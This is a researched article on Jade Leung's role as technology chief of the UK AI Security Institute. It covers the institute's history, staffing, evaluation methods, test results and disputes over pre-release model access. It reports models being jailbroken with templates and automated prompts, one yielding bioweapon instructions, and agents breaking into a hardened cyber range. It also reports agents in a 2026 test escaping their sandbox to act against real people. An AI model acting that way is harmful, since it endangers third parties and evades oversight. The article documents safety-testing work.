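# Jade Leung as chief technology officer of the UK AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute

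## Who Jade Leung is and what her post was

Jade Leung, a specialist in AI governance, was chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute until the end of September 2026 and led its technical work. The institute began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. It tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and informs the government about the risks they pose. Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 to join the government team that became the institute within weeks. From August 2025 she also advised the Prime Minister on AI. She is now the institute's vice-chair.

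Her background is more in governance than in machine learning. After a first degree in civil engineering, she completed an Oxford doctorate in international relations in 2019, with a thesis on who will govern AI. She helped found the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was its head of research and partnerships, according to GovAI's profile page, *Jade Leung*. She was also governance lead at OpenAI. In its second progress report, which announced her recruitment, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) credited her with leading the company's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that would match people across most intellectual tasks. Her work there focused on regulation, international governance and safety protocols for future models. GovAI also lists among her publications a paper on evaluating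 models for extreme risks, a subject close to her later job.

### The body she joined

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. Foundation models are AI systems trained on very large bodies of data, such as those behind ChatGPT. Safety was only part of the taskforce's original purpose. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers asked it to speed up the country's own capability in these models and to help the UK build and adopt safe ones. They chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and the taskforce was modelled on the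 Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic.

On 7 September 2023 the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce (the Taskforce). Hogarth explained the change in the Taskforce's first progress report (2023). He argued that more capable models might increase the dangers of cyberattack and biological misuse, and that a neutral third party had to evaluate the models, or AI companies would be "marking their own homework". He saw this as a matter of state capacity, meaning a government's ability to do a task itself, in this case assessing frontier models, with its own staff, tools, computing power and access. When he arrived in June, the Taskforce's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), employed one frontier AI researcher.

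The government depended on AI developers for access to their models. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly promised to open their models to the Taskforce, but the commitment was voluntary, meaning that no law obliged them to keep it. The most useful kind of access for a testing body is pre-deployment access, in which a developer lets outsiders test a model before the public can use it.

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. This renaming changed its remit more than any other. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute kept the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the rest of the Taskforce's mission, which was to find new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthen the UK's capabilities. The temporary team also became permanent. DSIT promised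 to fund it at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

DSIT gave the institute three functions: to run evaluations, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its developer's safeguards stop it from helping with harmful requests. The first evaluations were to cover abilities that could help an attacker, for instance in hacking, biology or chemistry; effects on society, such as bias and manipulation; the strength of safeguards; and signs that a model could deceive its overseers or copy itself beyond their control.

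DSIT stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. Leung's post therefore gave her no power to give orders to developers. Her staff could tell a company and ministers that the company's model was dangerous, but the company would still decide whether to release it. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Donelan (2023), then Technology Secretary, gave a reason for having a state body: tests that touch on national security need very sensitive knowledge and could put private testers in legal difficulty.

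The institute took its present name on 14 February 2025, when the government replaced its official page for the AI Safety Institute with one for the AI Security Institute. In a statement to the UK Parliament, ministers described a team focused on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and joint work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier models.

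The word "security" is slightly misleading, because most of what the renamed institute studies is still safety as DSIT used the term in 2023. DSIT then used "AI safety" for the prevention of harm from AI, and "AI security" for the protection of AI systems themselves against attack or theft. The emphasis did shift. The 2023 plan had included bias and effects on democracy, whereas ministers in 2025 spoke of weapons, hacking and crime. But at least six months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute still listed among its subjects how reliably models behave as intended, how AI might influence people's views, and how society could become more resilient to it.

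### Where the institute sits in government

Sources disagree about whether the institute belongs to the science department or to the Prime Minister's office. It belonged to the science department, DSIT, until July 2026, when a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke the department up. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government from the centre. Markson (2026) reported the same in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, for the trade publication Civil Service World. Two days after the fact sheet, in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, ministers said the institute would go to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts are compatible because that new office combines 10 Downing Street with the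 core functions of the Cabinet Office.

The AI Security Institute's official page on the government's website clearly lists the institute as part of the Cabinet Office. Much of the confusion comes from the institute's separate site. On 30 November 2026, four months after the break-up, the footer beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still listed DSIT as the parent department.

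### When she became chief technology officer

The date of her appointment is also less certain than most profiles suggest. Perrigo (2024), in *Jade Leung*, an entry in TIME magazine's list of influential people in AI, wrote that she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become chief technology officer of the new institute, and others have repeated the date. Her employer's documents suggest that she joined first and became chief technology officer later. On 30 October 2023 the Taskforce welcomed her as an expert in safety protocols and governance but gave her no title. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published in May, Hogarth listed her appointment as chief technology officer among the developments since February and added that she had joined the previous October.

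The employer's account is the better evidence. Hogarth was writing at the time about his own organisation, and he distinguished Leung's joining from her appointment, which there was no reason to do in a short magazine profile. So Leung joined the Taskforce in October 2023 and became chief technology officer between February and May 2024. She may well have done much the same work in the months between. On this dating, she held the title for about two and a half of her almost three years in the organisation.

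### The post and the posts around it

No published job description defines the role, so its content has to come from what people credited her with doing. Perrigo described two main tasks, staffing the young organisation and designing and overseeing evaluations of whether models could help someone carry out a cyber, biological or chemical attack. He called the second her key responsibility. The institute was also developing more speculative tests of whether an AI system could escape its designers' control. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) is vaguer but consistent with this account. It says she played a leading role in establishing the institute and helped to build its technical research capability and its programme of work, though an announcement of a new appointment is bound to be generous.

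Her job was different from Hogarth's, who has chaired the organisation since it was the Foundation Model Taskforce. When it was still the Taskforce, he reported to ministers and wrote its public progress reports.

The director ran the organisation day to day. DSIT announced in 2023 that it would look for a chief executive, but the institute's heads have since had the title of director. The first was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and who joined in time for the first progress report. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser on AI, took over in August 2026, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top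 team* (2026) reported. Leung was never director, though she sometimes spoke for the institute alongside the director. She and Ilott jointly signed *Our First Year*, the institute's review of its first twelve months.

It is harder to distinguish Leung's role from those of the research directors. Yarin Gal, who heads a machine learning group at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director in September 2023. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, announced two more in February 2024: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a Google DeepMind team working on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions as they grow more capable, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, who came to lead the work on societal impacts. Irving later became chief scientist. In May 2024 Hogarth grouped the three research directors and Leung in a "research leadership team", but did not say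 who reported to whom.

Others also worked on the evaluations. Nate Burnikell, now the institute's chief strategy officer, was head of safety in the original Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the UK government's biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he later set the institute's research strategy and led its technical research and evaluation teams as deputy director of its research unit. These duties overlap considerably with those Perrigo ascribed to Leung. Leung probably oversaw the whole technical programme as chief technology officer while Burnikell managed the teams within it, but the two descriptions do not establish that. The overlap is a good reason to credit a given test or finding to the institute, and to Leung only where a source names her.

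### Adviser to the Prime Minister, then vice-chair

On 15 August 2025 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, made Leung his adviser on AI. She succeeded Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had been vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Under the terms in the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025), she reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her brief went beyond testing to include economic growth and the country's preparation for the effects of AI. She kept the adviser role when Burnham succeeded Starmer, so she worked only part-time at the institute for her last thirteen months as chief technology officer.

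The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that she would step back from both jobs at the end of the month. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. The AI Taskforce is separate from the Taskforce she joined in 2023. Burnham's government created it in July 2026 to direct its AI strategy and to spread the use of AI through the public sector, which is closer to the work DSIT kept for itself when the institute began. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce, and Ilott, the institute's first director, runs it, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August.

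The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course". It did not name a new chief technology officer, and the institute does not appear to have announced one by early December 2026.

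## Building a technical staff and showing its work at two summits

The UK could build most of its state capacity itself by hiring researchers, writing tests and paying for computing power, but the companies controlled access to the models. Hogarth began with recruitment, and by October 2023 he was calling it the hardest challenge the Taskforce had faced.

### Recruiting researchers

When Hogarth arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD two months earlier to join. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce proposed to measure its growth by its researchers' total years of experience in frontier AI. Hogarth later called this total the institute's core performance measure. The figures below come from the progress reports, except for the last, which comes from the website of the institute (AISI).

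| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | no figure | over 50 |
| October 2023 | no figure | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | no figure |
| Mid-2026 | over 100 technical staff | no figure |

The headcount for February 2024 is ambiguous. Hogarth wrote that the institute had taken on 23 technical researchers, and a summary on AISI's blog describes all 23 as new since October. But the team's combined experience grew by only 18 years between November and January, which would be less than a year for each of 23 newcomers. Unless several senior people left in the same months, 23 was probably the size of the whole technical team. The 2026 figure may also count more kinds of staff, since "technical staff" could include engineers whom the earlier reports did not count as researchers.

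Adding up years of experience was a reasonable first measure for a team that existed because the civil service lacked this expertise. It shows whether the government is hiring specialists or moving generalists into new posts. But it measures only seniority. Hogarth did not define frontier experience, or explain whether a professor who kept a university post, as Gal did, counted as much as a full-time engineer. Years in machine learning are also a poor measure of a team's knowledge of biology or network intrusion, which the institute's tests require. It is unclear whether Leung's years in AI governance counted. In the May 2024 progress report, Hogarth gave a headcount but not the total years of experience.

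Pay was the main obstacle to recruitment. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce admitted that it could not match industry salaries and would have to "compete on mission" by offering the chance to build the first team in a G7 government able to evaluate frontier models. It was looking for the same people as AI companies were. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* described an advertisement for a senior research engineer with excellent knowledge of training, fine-tuning and evaluating the latest models.

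Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to Perrigo. In May 2026, institute staff below the senior leaders could earn at most £145,000 a year. Many had given up packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star in Malaysia. Some called their time at the institute a government "tour of duty", which suggests they did not plan to stay long.

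The institute also borrowed expertise it could not hire. Gal kept his post at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology, joined on secondment. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, worked with the Taskforce on hacking risks. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves, helped the Taskforce assess risks just beyond the current frontier. The number of partner organisations rose from 11 in October 2023 to more than 20 by February 2024.

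Two early recruits soon left. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, had come to help plan the research programme before the Bletchley summit, and he returned to academic work and advocacy after about six months. His departure was predictable, since his work was tied to the summit. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, was announced at the same time as Leung and joined to work on the effects of AI on society. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that Chowdhury and the institute would find "other ways of collaborating", in part so that she could concentrate on her other projects, and he gave no further reason. Her departure was more of a setback, because Hogarth described her as a research director and she had been there for only about three months.

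### Computing power

The Taskforce wanted its researchers to have the same resources as their counterparts at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It started on a smaller scale, working with the data science team at 10 Downing Street to give the researchers computing power. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI models run. Hogarth argued that public-sector and academic researchers had gone too long with much less computing power than industry. Some safety research, such as large experiments on the internal workings of models, is impractical without enough computing power.

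By mid-2026 AISI had £66 million a year in funding and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The institute appears to share that computing with many others, since in May 2024 Hogarth had described a £1.5 billion investment in computing as support for government and academia generally.

### How an evaluation works

The institute published its first test results on 20 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five large language models, identified only by colours. The public could already use all five, so the exercise tested the institute's staff and methods but did not depend on special access.

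An evaluation starts from a risk, such as a model helping a hacker, and a set of tasks that stand in for it. The testers combine public tasks with private ones they wrote themselves, because the model's training data may include the public tasks and their solutions. If a task requires the model to act as well as answer, they connect it to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a command line and a file editor. They then run the model, often several times on each task, and grade whether it complied with a harmful request, answered a question correctly or completed a job. Another language model does some of the grading, and people check a sample of its grades.

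The institute tested hacking with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones written by its own experts. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three attempts. The most capable models solved more than half of the high-school problems. At university level they could sometimes work out what a compiled program did, but made no progress on other kinds of problem. They did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, which is good evidence that they had not memorised solutions.

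The chemistry and biology test had more than 600 private questions, which the models answered in their own words. Human experts answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each question. Most of the models performed about as well as the experts, but they had specific weaknesses. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, for example, some invented functions that did not exist.

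AISI's summary that several models matched people with PhD-level training needs some qualification. Only two experts answered each question in basic biology, and three in advanced chemistry, so the human standard is based on very few people. The automated grader's marks also differed from human graders' marks fairly often on which answers were partly correct, though it almost never marked a wrong answer as right. More importantly, the questions mainly tested knowledge, and a model can give expert answers about biology without being much help to a novice in a laboratory.

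AISI tested whether the models could act on their own by giving them computing jobs, and measured the difficulty of each job by how long a human expert would need. Two of the models completed 20% to 40% of the jobs that would take an expert less than an hour. Neither completed any of the long jobs, which could take a person four to 20 hours. The models often made good plans for these but failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

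The models' safeguards did worst in the tests. AISI asked four of the models harmful questions, first directly and then with simple attacks, such as inserting the question into a prepared template. Most of the models usually refused when asked directly, although one complied with up to 28% of the private questions. With the attacks, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. To check whether the attacks made answers less accurate, and therefore less dangerous, the testers used the same attacks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial loss of accuracy.

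AISI sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model. Identifying the models publicly only by colour may have made publication easier, but it prevented the public from learning which company's safeguards were weakest.

Besides question sets and automated tasks, the institute uses red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model's abilities and try to break its safeguards. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* also describes human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task compared with existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring what matters to ministers, but they require human participants and take longer than automated tests. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the institute had to combine these methods because no single test was enough. By then it had evaluated 16 models.

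### Inspect

AISI ran the April 2024 exercise on Inspect, testing software it had built itself and released as open source that month. Inspect handles the work common to most evaluations. It sends prompts to a model, gives the model tools, holds conversations over several turns and can pass the answers to another model for grading. Testers add the tasks. Because anyone can use the software, a company or another government can repeat a test under the same conditions, which is difficult when each organisation writes its own code.

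Other governments and some leading AI developers were using Inspect by November 2024, when the institute released dozens of ready-made evaluations to run on it. The institute later added tools for reading long records of a model's actions and for running models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from real systems. These barriers can fail, as the institute found in July 2026 when agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people and organisations.

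Inspect may prove the most durable product of the institute's first year, because the software remains useful for testing later models. Test results go out of date within months, and the institute withholds many of them because they contain sensitive material.

### How far the models have come since 2024

AI models have far surpassed the results of April 2024, especially in hacking. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had 95 cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. It says the top level, expert, typically requires deep knowledge of cybersecurity. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks on average, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

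The institute had also begun to use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak point planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had broken into the range without human help in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

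The models started on a computer connected to the network, but without login details for the network. They had to take control of the Windows machines in a fictional company's research division. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the medians for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168. A median run used 73 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. That is about seven times the limit the institute had set for its longest tasks in 2024.

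The models got in by forming hypotheses about the defences, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of this as "original and experimental security research". AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. In 2024 the best models had struggled with competition problems for university students.

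The result does not show that these models could break into any company. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and disabled a Windows security feature because it worked badly in the simulation. Nobody was watching the network to respond to an attack. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol probably faced the same network and failed, so the mistake probably does not explain the whole result. De Zoete, the institute's head, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

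The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November 2026, after Leung had stepped down. The range took five months to build, so work on it probably began while she was still chief technology officer.

Safeguards have become harder to break, but they still fail. In 2024, simple templates defeated the safeguards of every model AISI attacked. In 2026, its red team used a custom algorithm and thousands of automated prompts to make one chatbot give instructions for a biological weapon, and needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The Star reported that the institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested.

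### Bletchley, November 2023

The government gave its new researchers a public role almost at once. For the first day of the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse of AI, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth wanted the demonstrations to ground the discussion in evidence and convince other governments that they had to act together before more capable systems appeared. Leung joined only in October, so she must have had little time to shape them. The institute does not credit her with any particular piece of the work in its accounts of this summit, the April 2024 exercise or the Seoul summit.

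Hogarth later linked the demonstrations to the companies' agreement to let governments test new models and to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's decision to turn the Taskforce into a lasting institute. The demonstrations at Bletchley cannot have prompted that decision, because Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the summit opened. The Taskforce's earlier progress may have persuaded him.

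The countries at Bletchley also agreed to produce an international report on the science of AI safety, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It was meant to review existing research and give governments a common account of the evidence. Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist who also sits on the institute's advisory board, chairs it, with representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The institute coordinates the project as its secretariat, while Bengio leads the drafting. The interim report, published on 17 May 2024, covered the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, the methods for assessing and reducing those risks, and the points on which scientists disagreed.

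The secretariat gave the institute international influence that did not depend on access to anyone's models. It also tied a report meant to be independent quite closely to the UK government, although so many other governments take part that the UK would find it harder to control the conclusions.

### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later, the institute announced an office in San Francisco, alongside the test results, Inspect and the interim scientific report. The office would let it recruit from the centre of the AI industry and work more closely with the US government. In Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, Donelan described the office as central to her plan for new international standards on AI safety.

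The UK also announced a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute that let them share expertise and exchange staff. It had signed a broader agreement with the United States in April, covering joint tests, research and standards. Another programme, on making society more resilient to AI, reflected the institute's view that many risks depend on how people use a model and cannot be found by testing the model alone.

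At the summit, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities without suitable protections, including the ability to help with chemical and biological weapons and to evade human oversight. The agreement did not set specific capability thresholds, and Ilott and Leung wrote six months later that the institute was still working on them with others. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments.

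Governments at the Seoul summit also agreed to link the new national institutes in a network. Hogarth hoped the institutes would divide the research among themselves and make it simpler for companies to deal with several countries on testing. By November 2024 the network had ten members and was about to hold its first meeting. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met again in Seoul in July 2026.

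Leung played a visible part in the later spread of such institutes. She travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and the country opened its own institute in 2026, though The Star did not report that her visit led to that decision. In May 2026, the UK institute agreed to share research and testing methods with its Australian counterpart.

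## Access to models before release

The institute can test any publicly available model, as it did in April 2024, but its findings then come too late to prevent a dangerous release. Pre-deployment access lets the institute test a model while the developer can still fix it, strengthen its safeguards or withhold it. The term does not specify how long the testers have, which version of the model they receive or what the developer must do with the results.

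Testers who get access to a model before release do not necessarily get deeper kinds of access. A developer can switch off the model's safeguards for them, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. This matters because attackers often get past safeguards after release. A developer could also show the testers how it trained the model, which would help them check whether the training data included their test questions. A company can agree to any of this, but the institute would need a legal power to demand it.

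| Kind of access | Does the institute have it? |
|---|---|
| Testing a public model | Yes, like anyone else |
| Testing a model before release | Often, when the developer agrees |
| Testing with safeguards switched off | Sometimes, as in the Zero Energy tests |
| Seeing how a developer trained a model | No general arrangement is public |
| A legal power to demand any of these | No |

### Promises without legal force

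Sunak (2023), in his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, announced the first promise, by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The "or" allowed the companies to offer only priority access, which could mean generous use of a model already on sale. Sunak gave no dates and mentioned no penalty for breaking the promise. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023).

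The Bletchley agreement of 2 November 2023 was broader. Ten countries and the EU took part, but China did not. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten companies, with Google and Google DeepMind as separate entries, which is probably why Hogarth counted nine. The participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society, and the statement called for tests before and after deployment.

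In the Bletchley statement, participants "recognised the importance" of working together, and governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place. No company committed to submitting a particular model to a particular body. Hogarth later wrote that companies had agreed at Bletchley that governments should test their models before release, which is a stronger claim than the statement supports. A UK government press release described the outcome more cautiously, as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for judging safety.

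The statement also gave governments a role mainly in testing models "developed within their countries". The UK had launched the most ambitious testing body, but most of the companies were American. Other governments were still responsible for protecting their citizens from models deployed in their countries, and governments planned to share results where it was safe. But on a plain reading, the United States had the first claim to oversee tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which became important in 2026.

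At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce.

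The companies' promise on outside testing was much weaker. In the text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, they agreed to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Possible evaluators included independent testers, a company's home government and other bodies its government considered appropriate. An American company could therefore keep the commitment without giving the UK institute access to a model.

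The government later signed memoranda with individual developers. It announced the one with Anthropic on 14 February 2025, the day the institute took its present name. That agreement was largely about using AI in public services, but Anthropic also agreed to keep working with the institute on the abilities and security risks of its models. OpenAI's memorandum followed in July 2025 and covered investment, public services and a programme for sharing technical information with the institute. In December 2025, Google DeepMind signed a wider partnership with the government and a separate research memorandum with the institute. Under the research memorandum, it agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas for joint research, including on monitoring models' written reasoning.

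None of the memoranda is legally binding, and they add less to pre-deployment access than one might expect from their publicity. Technical information is useful to testers but does not replace access to the model. Google DeepMind's research memorandum addresses model access most directly, but researchers can do much of the work it covers on models the company has already released.

No public account describes Leung's part in these negotiations, including whether she was involved in the promise Sunak announced in June 2023, when she was still at OpenAI. She had been in government for a few weeks at most when the Bletchley summit opened. As chief technology officer, she probably advised on what her testers needed from developers, but crediting her with the terms of any agreement would be a guess. By December 2025 she was also advising the Prime Minister.

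### What the institute found before release

Hogarth reported in February 2024 that the institute had started pre-deployment tests on "models from leading AI companies". His fourth progress report, in May, mentions tests on only one, "a frontier model before it was deployed". The Chancellor had announced these tests in the spring Budget. The institute may have started testing several models and finished testing only one. Hogarth named neither the model nor its developer and gave no results, so outsiders cannot judge how useful this first test was.

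The first clear public example came in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that the institute had tested the model beforehand. Anthropic said the institute had also shared the results with its American counterpart, under an agreement the two governments had signed in April. The public learned little about what the testers found.

The two institutes published much more after testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and the institutes issued their findings in November. They had tested its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, using question sets, tasks involving software tools, and red-teaming. They compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models to judge whether the new release had changed the level of risk.

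The upgrade brought modest gains in most of these tests. On hacking tasks that the UK institute rated as suitable for an apprentice, the model succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 29% for the best older model. On software engineering tasks it scored 66%, against 64%. The American testers asked it to improve other machine learning models. On a scale where 100% matched the best human improvement, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best older model. The safeguards did badly again, and both institutes found that publicly known attacks could routinely get round them.

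In December the institutes published joint tests of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They tested it on hacking, biology and software development, and found it broadly comparable to the older models except in cryptography. In the American hacking test, o1 solved 45% of the challenges, ten percentage points more than the best older model. It solved three cryptography problems that none of the older models had solved.

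Both exercises were short, and the institutes wrote that more time or resources might have changed the findings. This is a serious weakness in pre-deployment testing, because testers may miss a dangerous ability that they would have found with more time. A high score is more reliable, since it shows that the model has at least that level of ability.

It is harder to tell whether developers changed their models as a result. The best public evidence comes from the science department's annual report for 2025–26. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites that report for the claim that pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The department was describing its own institute, and the count does not show how serious the vulnerabilities were. Even so, early access is meant to find such weaknesses while the developer can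 still fix them.

### Three hard cases

In April 2024 POLITICO reported that most of the leading companies had not given the institute access to models before release. OpenAI and Meta were preparing new models that the institute had not received, and Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a test by the institute. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very hard to put into practice, and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a separate body in every country. Google DeepMind said it had given the institute access to some of its most capable models, but did not clearly say that it had done so before release.

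Hogarth responded a few weeks later that the institute had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. This does not contradict POLITICO, because he claimed only one completed test before deployment. Six months after Bletchley, the agreement had produced talks with several companies but very few tests. The release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June suggests that Clark's answer was sincere, at least for Anthropic.

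The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about the meaning of "release". Google let the public use an experimental version in March 2025 but did not declare the model generally available until June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Critics complained that Google had published safety information late and had shared the model with the institute only after the March launch. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute had been among the model's outside testers.

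Google's reply did not settle the question of timing. If a model counts as released only when its developer drops the "experimental" label, millions of people could be using it while the developer still claims to be giving pre-deployment access. A model should sensibly count as released once the public can use it, which makes the March launch the release. But the Seoul text is loose enough that Google could miss that date without clearly breaking its promise.

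Claude Mythos Preview raised the opposite problem in April 2026, because Anthropic released it only to selected organisations. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it. "Pre-deployment" is an awkward term for access to a model with such a limited release, but the access was valuable because the institute could measure for itself how well the model attacked a simulated company network, while other governments had to rely largely on what others told them. Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the risks to the financial system, according to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026).

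### The American request of September 2026

The institute lost this privilege when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September 2026 without giving it access. Anthropic restricted the model to a set of American organisations and promised to work with the US government on wider access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) noted that the US government had already placed temporary export restrictions on the previous generation in June.

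Business Matters and ITPro described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. If POLITICO was right about the March 2024 models, it was only the first time since mid-2024. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with industry, including Anthropic, but did not address the question of access. The institute did test OpenAI's new Astra model the same week.

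The US government's part became clearer on 24 September, when it emerged that its Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. This account comes from Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, which drew on POLITICO's reporting, and a British official confirmed it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. An American official gave a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the Astra test unless American agencies had finished testing Astra first.

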